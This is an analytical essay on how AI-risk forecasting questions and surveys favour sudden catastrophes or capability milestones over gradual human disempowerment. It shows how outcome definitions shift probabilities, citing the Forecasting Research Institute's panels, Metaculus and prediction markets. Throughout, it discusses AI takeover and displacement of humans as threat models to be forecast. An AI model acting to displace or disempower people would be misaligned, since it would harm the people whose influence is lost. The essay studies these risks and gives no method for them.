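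The 20 per cent from the interviews isn't a neutral benchmark for how many harm questions there should be, because people thinking about extinction will naturally mention disasters. The interviewers asked what would change people's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and most interviewees were experts who already worry about that.

A bigger problem is that the four categories don't separate sudden harms from slow ones. One of the Institute's examples of an AI harm is a company whose AI system causes at least 1,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, followed by a second such event within five years. This is a discrete catastrophe, though a modest one. An example from the social, political and economic category is whether, by 2070, more than half of American adults will spend more time communicating with AI than with other people outside work. This is close to the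 cultural side of gradual disempowerment, but the same category also covers legal limits on computing power, which have much less to do with disempowerment. So the count is good evidence against a general lean towards catastrophes, but it can't show how many questions were about a slow loss of influence.

The count is also old, since the Institute ran the project from May 2022 to October 2023, before some of today's most important portfolios existed.

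### The monthly expert panel

One of these newer portfolios is the Institute's own Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public since June 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the survey will run for three years, with a new set of questions, or "wave", roughly every month. The first three waves were about general progress, scientific discovery and adoption. The next four covered AI research, security and geopolitics, the economy, and robotics.

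The table sorts the main questions the Institute highlighted in its reports on waves 1 to 4 and 8 to 10, with each question's wave in brackets.

| Topic | Questions |
|---|---|
| AI capabilities | Scores on a hard mathematics benchmark and help with a Millennium Prize Problem (1–3); scores on a hard coding benchmark (4); length of software tasks that AI can complete, and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (8) |
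| Science and health | Sales of drugs discovered by AI, and scientific papers that engage with AI (1–3); deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, and US life expectancy (10) |
| Money and infrastructure | Private investment and electricity use (1–3); data-centre capacity and company value per employee (4); GDP growth (10) |
| Work | Working hours assisted by AI, and white-collar employment (1–3); entry-level hiring at technology companies (4) |
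| Daily life | Driverless ride-hailing and AI companionship (1–3); effects on thinking, decisions and relationships (8); life satisfaction and the value of AI to its users (10) |
| Government | Authoritarian states among the ten largest economies, and government restrictions on the release of an AI model (9) |
| Catastrophes and other harms | Deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity, from any cause or from AI; a smaller AI disaster; losses from cybercrime (9) |

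Only one of the first ten waves was mainly about major risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers that wave, which had questions about an AI catastrophe on the scale in the table, an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and how many of the ten largest economies a published democracy index would class as authoritarian by 2040. The last question would capture a rise caused by either coups or decades of erosion.

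Several questions from other waves are even closer to the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, in which institutions stop needing people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel forecast the value per employee of leading AI companies, which the median expert expected to rise from $14.2 million to $20 million by the end of 2030. Panellists also estimated when three companies with no more than five full-time staff would each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2032, and expected people with up to a year's experience to make up only about 7 or 8 per cent of new hires at the top technology companies through 2040, compared with 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023.

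The eighth wave approached the subject indirectly by asking whether AI would make Americans better or worse at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of experts expected an improvement, compared with 37 per cent of the public. Slightly more of the public (39 per cent) expected people to get worse. Experts were much more pessimistic about relationships, with more than two-thirds expecting people to become worse at forming meaningful ones.

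LEAP therefore has more questions about slow social change than about catastrophes, but none of those in the table is about whether people will still have a say in how their society works. Vagueness alone doesn't justify the omission, because the panel also forecasts the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is notoriously hard to define. The Institute wrote a definition, and the question resolves positively if more than half of the panellists agree that such a system exists. The Institute could ask them to vote on human influence in the same way, although agreeing on a definition would be harder.

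One great advantage of capability questions is that forecasters can find out how wrong they were much sooner than they will with questions about the erosion of democracy. The median expert in the fourth wave expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent on the coding benchmark in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on a recent set of the benchmark's problems.

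### A dashboard built around catastrophes

LEAP's mix of questions understates the Institute's interest in disasters. Connacher Murphy, who works on LEAP, explained in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* that the Institute mostly studies risks in separate projects so it can recruit people who know each risk well.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), launched that September, is a portfolio of this kind. Four AI models, which at launch came from OpenAI and Anthropic, search the web and submit probabilities with a short rationale, and the dashboard shows the median. The models update their forecasts every week. AIRO groups its questions under total catastrophic risk, AI catastrophes, biological risk, cyber risk and other AI harms.

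Nearly every question in AIRO is about a discrete catastrophe or a running total of damage. The headline question is about an AI-related catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity. Others ask about harm from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models also estimate the probability of "AI-enabled human disempowerment". A sudden takeover could also disempower people, so this question isn't necessarily about gradual loss.

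AIRO's lean toward catastrophes probably has little to do with which questions are easy to ask. AI models don't get tired, and the Institute points out that they can forecast many more outcomes than a human panel could. AIRO's organisers wrote questions about catastrophic risk because they set out to track it.

### Metaculus in 2026

A newer count for Metaculus has to be small, because a mid-2026 listing of its AI questions showed only 24, with the number of forecasters for each. The table assigns each question to one group by the subject of its title. "Capabilities" includes test scores, contests between AI and people, and the arrival of general AI. The last column totals the forecasters for each group's questions, so anyone who answered two questions counts twice.

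| Subject | Questions | Forecasters, added up |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | about 4,050 |
| Chips | 5 | 269 |
| AI companies | 5 | 230 |
| Catastrophe or injury | 3 | 813 |
| Government action | 3 | 79 |
| Jobs and culture | 2 | 45 |

These 24 questions are not a random sample. Users can sort the listing in different ways, and Metaculus has a separate Labor Hub, so it presumably has more questions on work than the table shows. The proportions still roughly match the 2024 count. Two-thirds of the questions are about capabilities, chips and AI companies, and only one in eight is about physical harm.

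Forecasters are spread across topics much less evenly than the questions are. Two questions on when the first general AI system will arrive, one of which uses a weaker definition, had about 3,600 forecasters between them, or roughly two-thirds of the total. The three questions on catastrophe or injury had 15 per cent, and the two on jobs and culture, which come closest to gradual disempowerment, had less than 1 per cent.

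One of those two is whether an AI-created song will reach the Billboard Hot 100 before 2027. The other is whether employment in US finance and professional services will fall by more than 1 per cent in any single month before 2030. The employment question shows how drafting can turn a question about slow harm into one about sudden harm. If employment fell by 0.9 per cent every month for three years, more than a quarter of those jobs would disappear, but the question as worded in its title would resolve negatively. A single bad month in an ordinary recession could resolve it positively.

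### Ragnarök and the frozen bank accounts

The other catastrophe questions belong to the Ragnarök series, which divides the risk into steps. One question is whether an AI failure will be the cause if a global catastrophe occurs, and in mid-2026 the community put the probability at 25 per cent. Another is whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by at least 95 per cent, which the community put at 30 per cent. Multiplying the two suggests that about 7.5 per cent of global catastrophes would be AI disasters that kill nearly everyone. Neither figure gives the probability that a global catastrophe will occur.

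The first question in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) had 384 forecasters at an earlier count and 468 by mid-2026. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* had 16. That question came out of the conditional trees project and covers AI systems that freeze bank accounts, block voters or restrict travel. Even the earlier Ragnarök count is 24 times as large.

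That ratio exaggerates the difference in interest. The Ragnarök question opened on 13 October 2018, nearly six years before the Forecasting Research Institute's August 2024 report, and the Institute was posting its own questions to platforms only around the time of that report. The Ragnarök question is also much easier to answer. People can guess what might cause a global catastrophe, but the administrative question has five alternative criteria, each with its own threshold. The Institute suspected that its complicated questions would be less fun and attract fewer people, though it had not tested this.

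Other questions on the site suggest that novelty and simplicity attract forecasters. A question on whether a robot or AI would injure a human in the coming months also had 16 forecasters, though an injury is easy to date. In July 2024, by contrast, the top five questions on Metaculus included one on whether an AI company would be a military power five years after the arrival of general AI, and one on how many digital people there might be by then. Forecasters evidently don't mind questions about shifts in power if these are vivid enough. Quick scoring can't explain Ragnarök's popularity either, since its question resolves in January 2100. A fairer test would compare the administrative question with the same project's question on large-scale deaths from AI, over the same period and on the same site.

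### What people bet on

Kalshi and Polymarket, the two big commercial prediction markets, instead choose questions that will attract trading. Sports make up 80 to 90 per cent of Kalshi's trading, depending on the estimate. The fullest survey of the rest is an essay in Asterisk (2026) by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, partly in competition with the markets.

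The essay covers about 194,000 markets from January 2024 to early March 2026. It excludes sports, cryptocurrency, entertainment and similar categories, then uses AI tools to pick out the markets that might be useful to people other than the bettors, which leaves 6,797, or 3.5 per cent. The largest group is for monitoring risks, mostly geopolitical ones such as a Pakistani strike on India, and has 2,821 markets and $3.8 billion in trades. AI has only "some dozens" of markets and $25 million in trades.

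Those AI markets are mainly about which lab will have the top model on a given date. Kalshi runs a weekly market called "Best AIs this week?", which relies on Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. The author can't imagine that a company choosing a supplier or a policymaker choosing a regulation would learn much from these markets. The essay describes no large market on AI disasters or on a loss of human influence.

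Betting sites are poorly suited to questions about disasters, partly because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. In *Mantic Monday* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also notes that American regulators accept sports betting but frown on potentially "insensitive" markets, such as those on wars. They would presumably frown on a market in mass deaths from AI too. Alexander lists big questions that these sites lack, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether the AI bubble will burst. Some take too long to resolve, some are conditional, and some are hard to resolve at all. He thinks these problems have potential solutions, but the platforms have little reason to pursue them while sports betting is so profitable.

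Listing better questions wouldn't be enough, because the serious markets that already exist attract little money. *Building the truth machine* reports on a dataset of political markets from both sites. Only 1.3 per cent of them count as "reportable", meaning that it would be expensive to move the price by five cents, or five percentage points of probability. The article gives the example of a New York business owner who wants to know whether the mayor will raise corporate taxes, a need that it says is unmet. Kalshi had a market on that, with less than $30,000 in total trades. The article also suggests a market on whether AI will displace more than 10 per cent of jobs in a given sector by 2030, which would be a fair partial measure of gradual disempowerment.

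Thinly traded markets can still forecast well. *Building the truth machine* cites research on the 2024 US election in which PredictIt, a small site that capped each position at $850, predicted 93 per cent of outcomes correctly, against 78 per cent for Kalshi and 67 per cent for Polymarket. But in the Asterisk data, higher volume was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, as any market on a slow change would have to. Questions of public value haven't always attracted many traders, either. Kalshi's weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged about $8,000 each in trading volume, and one gave a 3 per cent chance of a surge in German cases, which arrived with the Omicron variant a week later.

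### Catastrophes, milestones or whatever draws a crowd

AIRO and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lean towards catastrophes, and both were about catastrophic risk from the start, but that description fits the public platforms poorly.

The questions listed on Metaculus lean slightly towards capability milestones, and the ones people answer lean heavily that way. The 2024 count of Metaculus and Manifold questions together also leaned towards milestones. LEAP has many milestone questions too, but it spreads its questions so widely across work, health, money and government that no single lean describes it well. The organisers' choices matter more than popularity in LEAP, because panellists answer the questions they receive.

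Kalshi and Polymarket list the questions that attract traders, and their AI markets are about the race between AI labs because people enjoy betting on races. Popularity also partly explains the mix of questions on Metaculus, where users choose which ones to answer. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander complains that both prediction markets and Metaculus offer only a small sample of questions of general interest.

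Streetlight bias could still be shaping these portfolios, but it would mostly favor questions about AI capabilities, because a benchmark score is easier to check than a death toll and far easier than a loss of influence. Sudden disasters get more attention than slow losses in AIRO and among forecasters on Metaculus, where the gap is wide even if the age of the Ragnarök questions inflates it. In LEAP, slow changes have more questions than disasters do.

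## How the definition of the bad outcome changes the probability

A set of forecasting questions can be mostly about one kind of harm even if every forecast is good. Readers may then mistake an accurate estimate of the chance of a sudden AI catastrophe for the chance that AI turns out badly.

### Error and omission

Suppose that a sudden AI catastrophe this century has a probability of 5 per cent, that gradual disempowerment has a probability of 10 per cent, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of both. (These figures are made up.) The chance of at least one of them is:

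5% + 10% − 2% = 13%

Adding the 5 per cent chance of the catastrophe to the 10 per cent chance of the slow loss counts the futures with both harms twice, so the 2 per cent chance of both must be subtracted. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 3 would have only the catastrophe, 8 only the slow loss, 2 both and 87 neither.

A forecaster who gives the catastrophe 5 per cent is exactly right, but a minister who reads that figure as the total risk from AI leaves out the 8 points from the slow loss. Better data and more careful forecasters can reduce errors, such as giving the catastrophe 1 per cent, but they can't reveal this kind of omission unless somebody also asks about the slow loss.

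Scoring the forecast doesn't reveal the slow loss either. In the eight futures where humanity slowly loses its influence without a catastrophe, the catastrophe question resolves "No" and the forecaster gets an almost perfect Brier score of (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025.

The size of the omission depends on how often a sudden catastrophe and a slow loss occur in the same future. If the probability of catastrophe is 5 per cent and that of slow loss is 10 per cent, the total ranges from 10 per cent, if every catastrophe occurs in a future that also has a slow loss, to 15 per cent, if the two never coincide. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which slow damage ends in a sudden collapse, implies a large overlap and a smaller omission. The omission is larger if institutions keep working but stop serving people, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

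### An experiment with 22 forecasters

Real forecasts also change a great deal with the definition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, whom the researchers found through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism movement. The participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

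The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, which must start before 2100, the world's population stays below one million, or its annual GDP stays below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years. This definition is so demanding that AI systems could seize every government, kill half of humanity and confine the rest to reservations forever without meeting it, as long as annual GDP stayed above the threshold.

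In the adversarial collaboration described in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, *Risk Analysis*), the median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Even that fall owed little to the sceptics. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention AI risk was getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's arguments well.

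Broadening the definition of a bad outcome changed the sceptics' estimates far more than eight weeks of argument had. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, which included extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and very low well-being among survivors. The table gives the medians.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap in points | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
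|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 | 167 |
| Any of the wider set by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |

Both the outcome and the time horizon change between the first row and the last. The abstract of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* compares those two rows, which makes the two groups appear to nearly agree. The middle row, which comes from an appendix, separates the effect of changing the outcome from the effect of changing the horizon.

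Widening the set of outcomes raised the sceptics' probability by about 7.5 percentage points, and extending the horizon raised it by another 22. For the concerned group, the wider set added 15 points and the longer horizon only 5. About three-quarters of the sceptics' increase therefore came from allowing more time, while the same share of the concerned group's increase came from counting more kinds of harm.

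Whether the wider set of outcomes or the longer horizon brought the groups closer depends on how the gap is measured. In percentage points, the wider set increased the gap and only the longer horizon narrowed it. As a ratio, the wider set accounted for most of the narrowing, because the concerned estimate fell from 167 times the sceptical one to less than five times. The ratio seems more relevant to whether the two groups see the risk in a similar way. A reader might dismiss the whole subject if the chance were 0.12 per cent, but hardly anybody would dismiss a 7.6 per cent chance of disaster within a lifetime.

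These comparisons are rough. Nobody asked about existential catastrophe alone over 1,000 years, so the two changes can't be tried in the opposite order. With 11 people in each group, one or two answers can shift a median. The medians for separate periods also don't have to add up to the median for the whole. The 30 per cent figure comes from the sceptics' median estimate of a 70 per cent chance of avoiding all the bad outcomes for 1,000 years. But their medians for the separate periods were 7.6 per cent before 2100, 12 per cent in the following century and 20 per cent from then until 3023, which add up to nearly 40 per cent.

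### Surviving in misery

Most of the sceptics' 7.6 per cent comes from outcomes other than mass death. The next table shows each part of the wider set, again with medians.

| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction on purpose | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction on purpose | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
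| Population falls below half its 2023 level | 1% | 5% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Very low well-being, mainly without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |

"Very low" means people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at 5.7. Rosenberg and colleagues gave a global surveillance state as an example for the misuse row. The last row covers misaligned AI, accidents, and "other decentralized effects on society".

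The last row is the closest of the six to gradual disempowerment, and the sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did. This fits a difference in outlook that the researchers found between the groups. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which made rapid human extinction seem far-fetched. That assumption gives no reason to doubt a slow catastrophe, so someone who holds it could, without contradiction, worry more about gradual disempowerment than about a robot uprising.

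Some of the sceptics' other arguments count against both. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks to still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and businesses to adopt AI more slowly than its enthusiasts predict. If institutions still need people for a few essential jobs, they keep some of their incentive to treat people well.

The row also leaves out a large part of what Kulveit and colleagues describe. People who had lost all their influence but lived comfortably would rate their lives well above 4, so the wider set would not include them. They would probably fall under another option in the survey, in which powerful AI is in wide use, most people are still alive and well-being is above 8 out of 10. That option does not specify who is in charge. The concerned group gave it 38 per cent and the sceptics 13.5 per cent.

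### The year AI takes over from humans

One question in the survey was directly about power. Participants named the year, if any, by which they expected to agree that AI had "displaced humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future". To meet that standard, AI would have to dominate people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

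The gap of four centuries is surprising because the groups agreed about the technology. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. The sceptics expected the remaining tasks to matter a lot, especially physical ones. They also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop such AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group. Some sceptics thought that humans and AI might gradually merge, which Rosenberg and colleagues admit doesn't fit their resolution criteria.

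These dates give a rough idea of how much a list of bad outcomes can leave out. Someone who holds all the concerned group's median views thinks there is at least a 50 per cent chance that AI will have displaced humans by 2045, but only a 35 per cent chance that any outcome in the wider set will happen by 2100. That leaves at least 15 percentage points for futures in which AI has displaced humans and none of the listed harms has happened by 2100. For a typical sceptic, who gives a 50 per cent chance of displacement by 2450 and a 30 per cent chance of a listed harm within 1,000 years, the same subtraction leaves at least 20 points.

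Whether those points belong in a total for AI risk depends partly on values. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily mind AI replacing humans as the main force in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges in its summary of the project that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. The points also don't isolate gradual disempowerment, because AI could displace humans within a week without bloodshed.

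One member of the concerned group cut their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65 to 55 per cent because they had come to put more weight on scenarios in which AI takes over but doesn't immediately wipe people out. It might, for instance, preserve some of them for the sake of trade with distant aliens. The participant put about 10 per cent on a takeover without extinction. Someone who saw only the headline figure would think the risk had fallen by 10 points, but the participant had mostly moved it to an outcome outside the definition.

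Two details of the definition led one sceptic to revise their forecast, though neither was about what AI is likely to do. The sceptic first went from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, partly after realising that a collapse this century would count even if the extinction it led to came much later. They then went down to 0.2 per cent after working out that a world economy of less than $1 trillion implied the death of at least 85 per cent of the population.

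### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

Even when the bad outcome is defined by deaths, the probability depends heavily on how many deaths are required. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a "catastrophe" as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to Longterm Wiki, experts gave a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

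Such figures are easy to misreport as the probability of a different outcome. EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion* presents the 6 and 1 per cent as the chance of extinction from AI, but they cover extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Rosenberg and colleagues put the superforecasters' median for extinction due to AI at 0.4 per cent, so presenting their 1 per cent as the AI figure more than doubles it.

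A more recent survey has an even wider spread. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how likely an AI-driven event is to kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median expert gave 5 per cent by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly and 1 per cent if it progresses slowly.

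A newspaper could therefore quote a single survey correctly and report either that experts think an AI disaster is more likely than not or that they put it at one in a hundred. The comparison isn't exact, because the 62 per cent isn't tied to any assumption about the speed of progress, but speed matters much less than the threshold. Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the probability of mass death by five. Lowering the threshold from more than 800 million deaths to 50 deaths or expensive damage multiplies the probability by at least twelve.

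The threshold also changes which group looks more worried. Superforecasters were the less worried group in both the 2022 tournament and the adversarial collaboration, but here they gave the smaller event 70 per cent, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. The general public gave it only 35 per cent. The forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. People can expect such accidents without believing that AI threatens civilisation. Some panellists thought early disasters would make mass death less likely, because governments would respond with protective rules.

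The damage threshold in a question can affect the probability as much as the death threshold. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80 per cent chance to *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The median LEAP expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the event on their panel's list would happen by 2031, assuming it happened by 2050. Multiplying that by the 62 per cent chance that it happens by 2050 gives about 15 per cent. The forecasters and dates were different, and the Metaculus question requires twice as many deaths. But it requires only a hundredth of the damage, and a software failure can cost $1 billion without hurting anybody.

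The probability also depends on what counts as being due to AI. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, gave existential catastrophe from AI about 0.2 per cent but put 1.5 per cent on AI causing the death of at least 60 per cent of humanity within five years. The second figure was higher partly because the death toll was lower, and partly because the question counted any catastrophe that would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. Blake expected AI to be involved in so much of life by then that almost any catastrophe other than something like an asteroid strike would count. A nuclear war, for example, might count if AI had shifted the balance of power beforehand.

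The LEAP panel also disagreed about which catastrophes count as AI-related. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Panellists who gave a higher share told the Forecasting Research Institute that a catastrophe without AI was becoming hard to imagine, while those who gave a lower share treated other dangers as separate. Two forecasters could therefore agree on what will happen and still give different probabilities for an "AI-related" disaster. This problem would be worse for gradual disempowerment, because AI, employers, voters and governments would all have contributed to it over decades.

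### Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

A series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that questions people who publish at the main AI conferences, has the wording that comes closest to including slow losses. The October 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents, far more than any of the panels above, but they were only 15 per cent of the people contacted at working email addresses. AI Impacts seems not to have published a newer edition. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), but the AI Impacts blog's list of posts didn't include them in January 2026.

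Half of the researchers surveyed gave a probability of 5 per cent or more that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article argues that the question's framing makes the apocalypse seem more likely than it is.

The question joins extinction and disempowerment with "or", which makes the answers hard to use for studying slow losses. A respondent who answers 5 per cent might mean 5 per cent for extinction and almost nothing for disempowerment, or the reverse. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe" also leads people to think of something as bad as extinction, so they might not count a comfortable population without influence. The usual version has no deadline, so its results aren't directly comparable with forecasts for 2100. In 2023 AI Impacts gave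 some participants a new version with the words "within the next 100 years".

Another version of the question covers the same outcomes, but only if they result from human inability to control advanced AI. According to a comment on a forecasting question at Mantic, the median answer to that version was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general wording. The two medians are logically inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different respondents answered the two versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Naming a cause most likely made the disaster easier to imagine.

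By the logic of the earlier example, this is an error, because a narrower definition should produce a lower number and here it produced a higher one. At least some of the difference between definitions therefore comes from how people react to wording. The means also vary across similar questions, from 9 to 19.4 per cent according to the EA Crux Project. They are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

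The version about control also fits gradual disempowerment less well than the other. The last stage that David Duvenaud describes doesn't require any AI system to disobey its operator, so respondents who pictured rogue machines would have had no reason to count it.

Some definitions are wider still. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic harm, and some researchers have asked whether AI will leave the future much less valuable than it could have been. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one respondent recalls giving answers of about 65 per cent and expecting other reputable people to give 10. The respondent thinks questions about falling short of humanity's maximum potential call for especially high probabilities, because people are unlikely to set things up perfectly and small early differences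 may have huge effects later. Under that definition, the probability depends largely on how good the forecaster thinks the future could have been, so someone who expects a pleasant but unambitious future could give a higher number than someone who fears a war.

### Why subtraction doesn't work

Subtracting one group's forecast from another's is not a reliable way to estimate the probability of disempowerment. AI researchers give 5 per cent to extinction or disempowerment, which is 4.6 points more than the 0.4 per cent superforecasters give to extinction from AI, but the two groups are very different and only one of the forecasts had a deadline. If the researchers' own estimate of extinction is 4 per cent, only about one point is left for disempowerment, rather than 4.6.

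Even if the two forecasts came from the same people and used the same deadline, subtracting one from the other would give the probability of every kind of disempowerment that people survive, from a sudden machine coup to fifty years of gradual decline. The forecast of "AI-enabled human disempowerment" on the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard also combines sudden and gradual cases.

No published forecast seems to isolate gradual disempowerment, so there is no real figure to replace the 10 per cent in the example. The sceptics' estimate of disaster by 2100 rose about sixtyfold when the definition widened, which is good reason to think a narrow definition can leave out a lot of the risk. But the omitted risk could be much smaller than 8 percentage points, or larger.

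To find out how much the definition changes the probability, researchers would need three probabilities from the same people for the same date: one for a sudden catastrophe, one for a loss of human influence without any takeover event, and one for both. Rosenberg and colleagues' question about displacement suggests a way to do without the missing resolution criteria, because it only asked participants when they themselves would agree that displacement had happened. But two people who both answer 2045 may expect quite different things.

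## Whether the available estimates skew priorities

Gradual disempowerment has no published probability of its own, and critics of forecasting fear that risks with estimates get priority over risks without them. For that to happen, readers must give a risk more weight because it has an estimate, and funders, researchers or governments must then act on the difference. If either condition fails, the imbalance in forecasting questions does little harm outside forecasting.

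### Which risks have numbers

Published estimates cover much more than machine takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continue. But catastrophic harm meant something like more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

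The British government deliberately separates risks by speed. Its *National Risk Register 2026* assesses the likelihood and potential damage of what the Cabinet Office calls acute risks, "discrete events requiring an emergency response". A separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks, from antimicrobial resistance to AI. Its chapter on AI gives no likelihood. Officials explain that they used workshops and scenarios instead because chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective.

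This is almost exactly the split that critics of forecasting describe, though the officials did consider the slow harms. They warn that automation could reduce employment and therefore income tax revenue, which is close to Kulveit's example of a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labour. In a neighbouring chapter, they consider whether a few dominant technology companies might threaten to relocate unless governments cut taxes and regulation. But none of the example remedies in the AI chapter deals with jobs or the tax base. They are a security institute that tests advanced models, a health service laboratory and a research programme on AI security.

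The division also hasn't obviously favoured sudden AI takeover. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office that the 2025 register mentioned AI as a chronic risk and that the science ministry's AI risk register included loss of control. He did not commit to including it in the next edition. That edition appeared in July with seven new risks, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats, according to Defence Online (2026).

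Acute risks may still get more regular attention. The register had new editions in 2025 and 2026, while ministers plan to publish the next analysis of chronic risks before the end of the current Parliament. This is weak evidence of neglect, since slow risks need less frequent updates.

### How a fairly good option can stop the search

No experiment seems to have tested whether people who read AI forecasts favour risks that have numerical estimates. The closest evidence comes from economics, where *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that accurate information about one option can leave a whole group worse off.

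In their model, people choose among projects of unknown value in two rounds. They know how common good and bad projects are, but not which projects are good. They choose in turn and can see one another's choices. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project someone tried, and in the second round anyone can switch. Two people who pick the same project each get its full value.

Suppose there are five people and five projects. Each project has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 30 per cent chance of being worth 4 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 10. An untried project is therefore worth, on average:

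0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.2

With no other information, the five people each try a different project to learn the most for the second round. The chance that at least one project is worth 10 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. The chance that all five are worthless is 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent. In the remaining 51 per cent of cases, the best project is worth 4. Everybody moves to the best project in the second round and gets 0.513 × 4 + 0.410 × 10 = 6.15 on average. Adding the average of 2.2 from the first round gives each person 8.35.

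Now suppose everybody learns at the start that one particular project is worth 4. Anyone who tries an unknown project instead gives up 4 − 2.2 = 1.8 in the first round. In return, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding a project worth 10, which would bring them 6 more in the second round, so the expected gain is only 0.6. All five people therefore take the 4 twice and get 8 each, and nobody finds a project worth 10.

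An explorer's discovery would also help the other four people. The group would gain 5 × 0.6 = 3 from one person's exploration and lose 1.8, but the explorer bears the entire loss and gets a fifth of the gain, so each person would like somebody else to explore.

| What everybody knows at the start | Expected total per person | Chance of finding a 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.35 | 41% |
| One project is worth 0 | 7.75 | 34% |
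| One project is worth 4 | 8.00 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20.00 | 100% |

The total in the second row is low only because one of the five projects is now certain to be a dud. People still explore the other four. A middling project can stop them from exploring, but with these odds, that leaves them worse off than having no information only if the project is worth between 2.5 and about 4.29. If it were worth less, they would keep exploring. If it were worth more, they would stop, but taking it twice would yield more than they could expect with no information.

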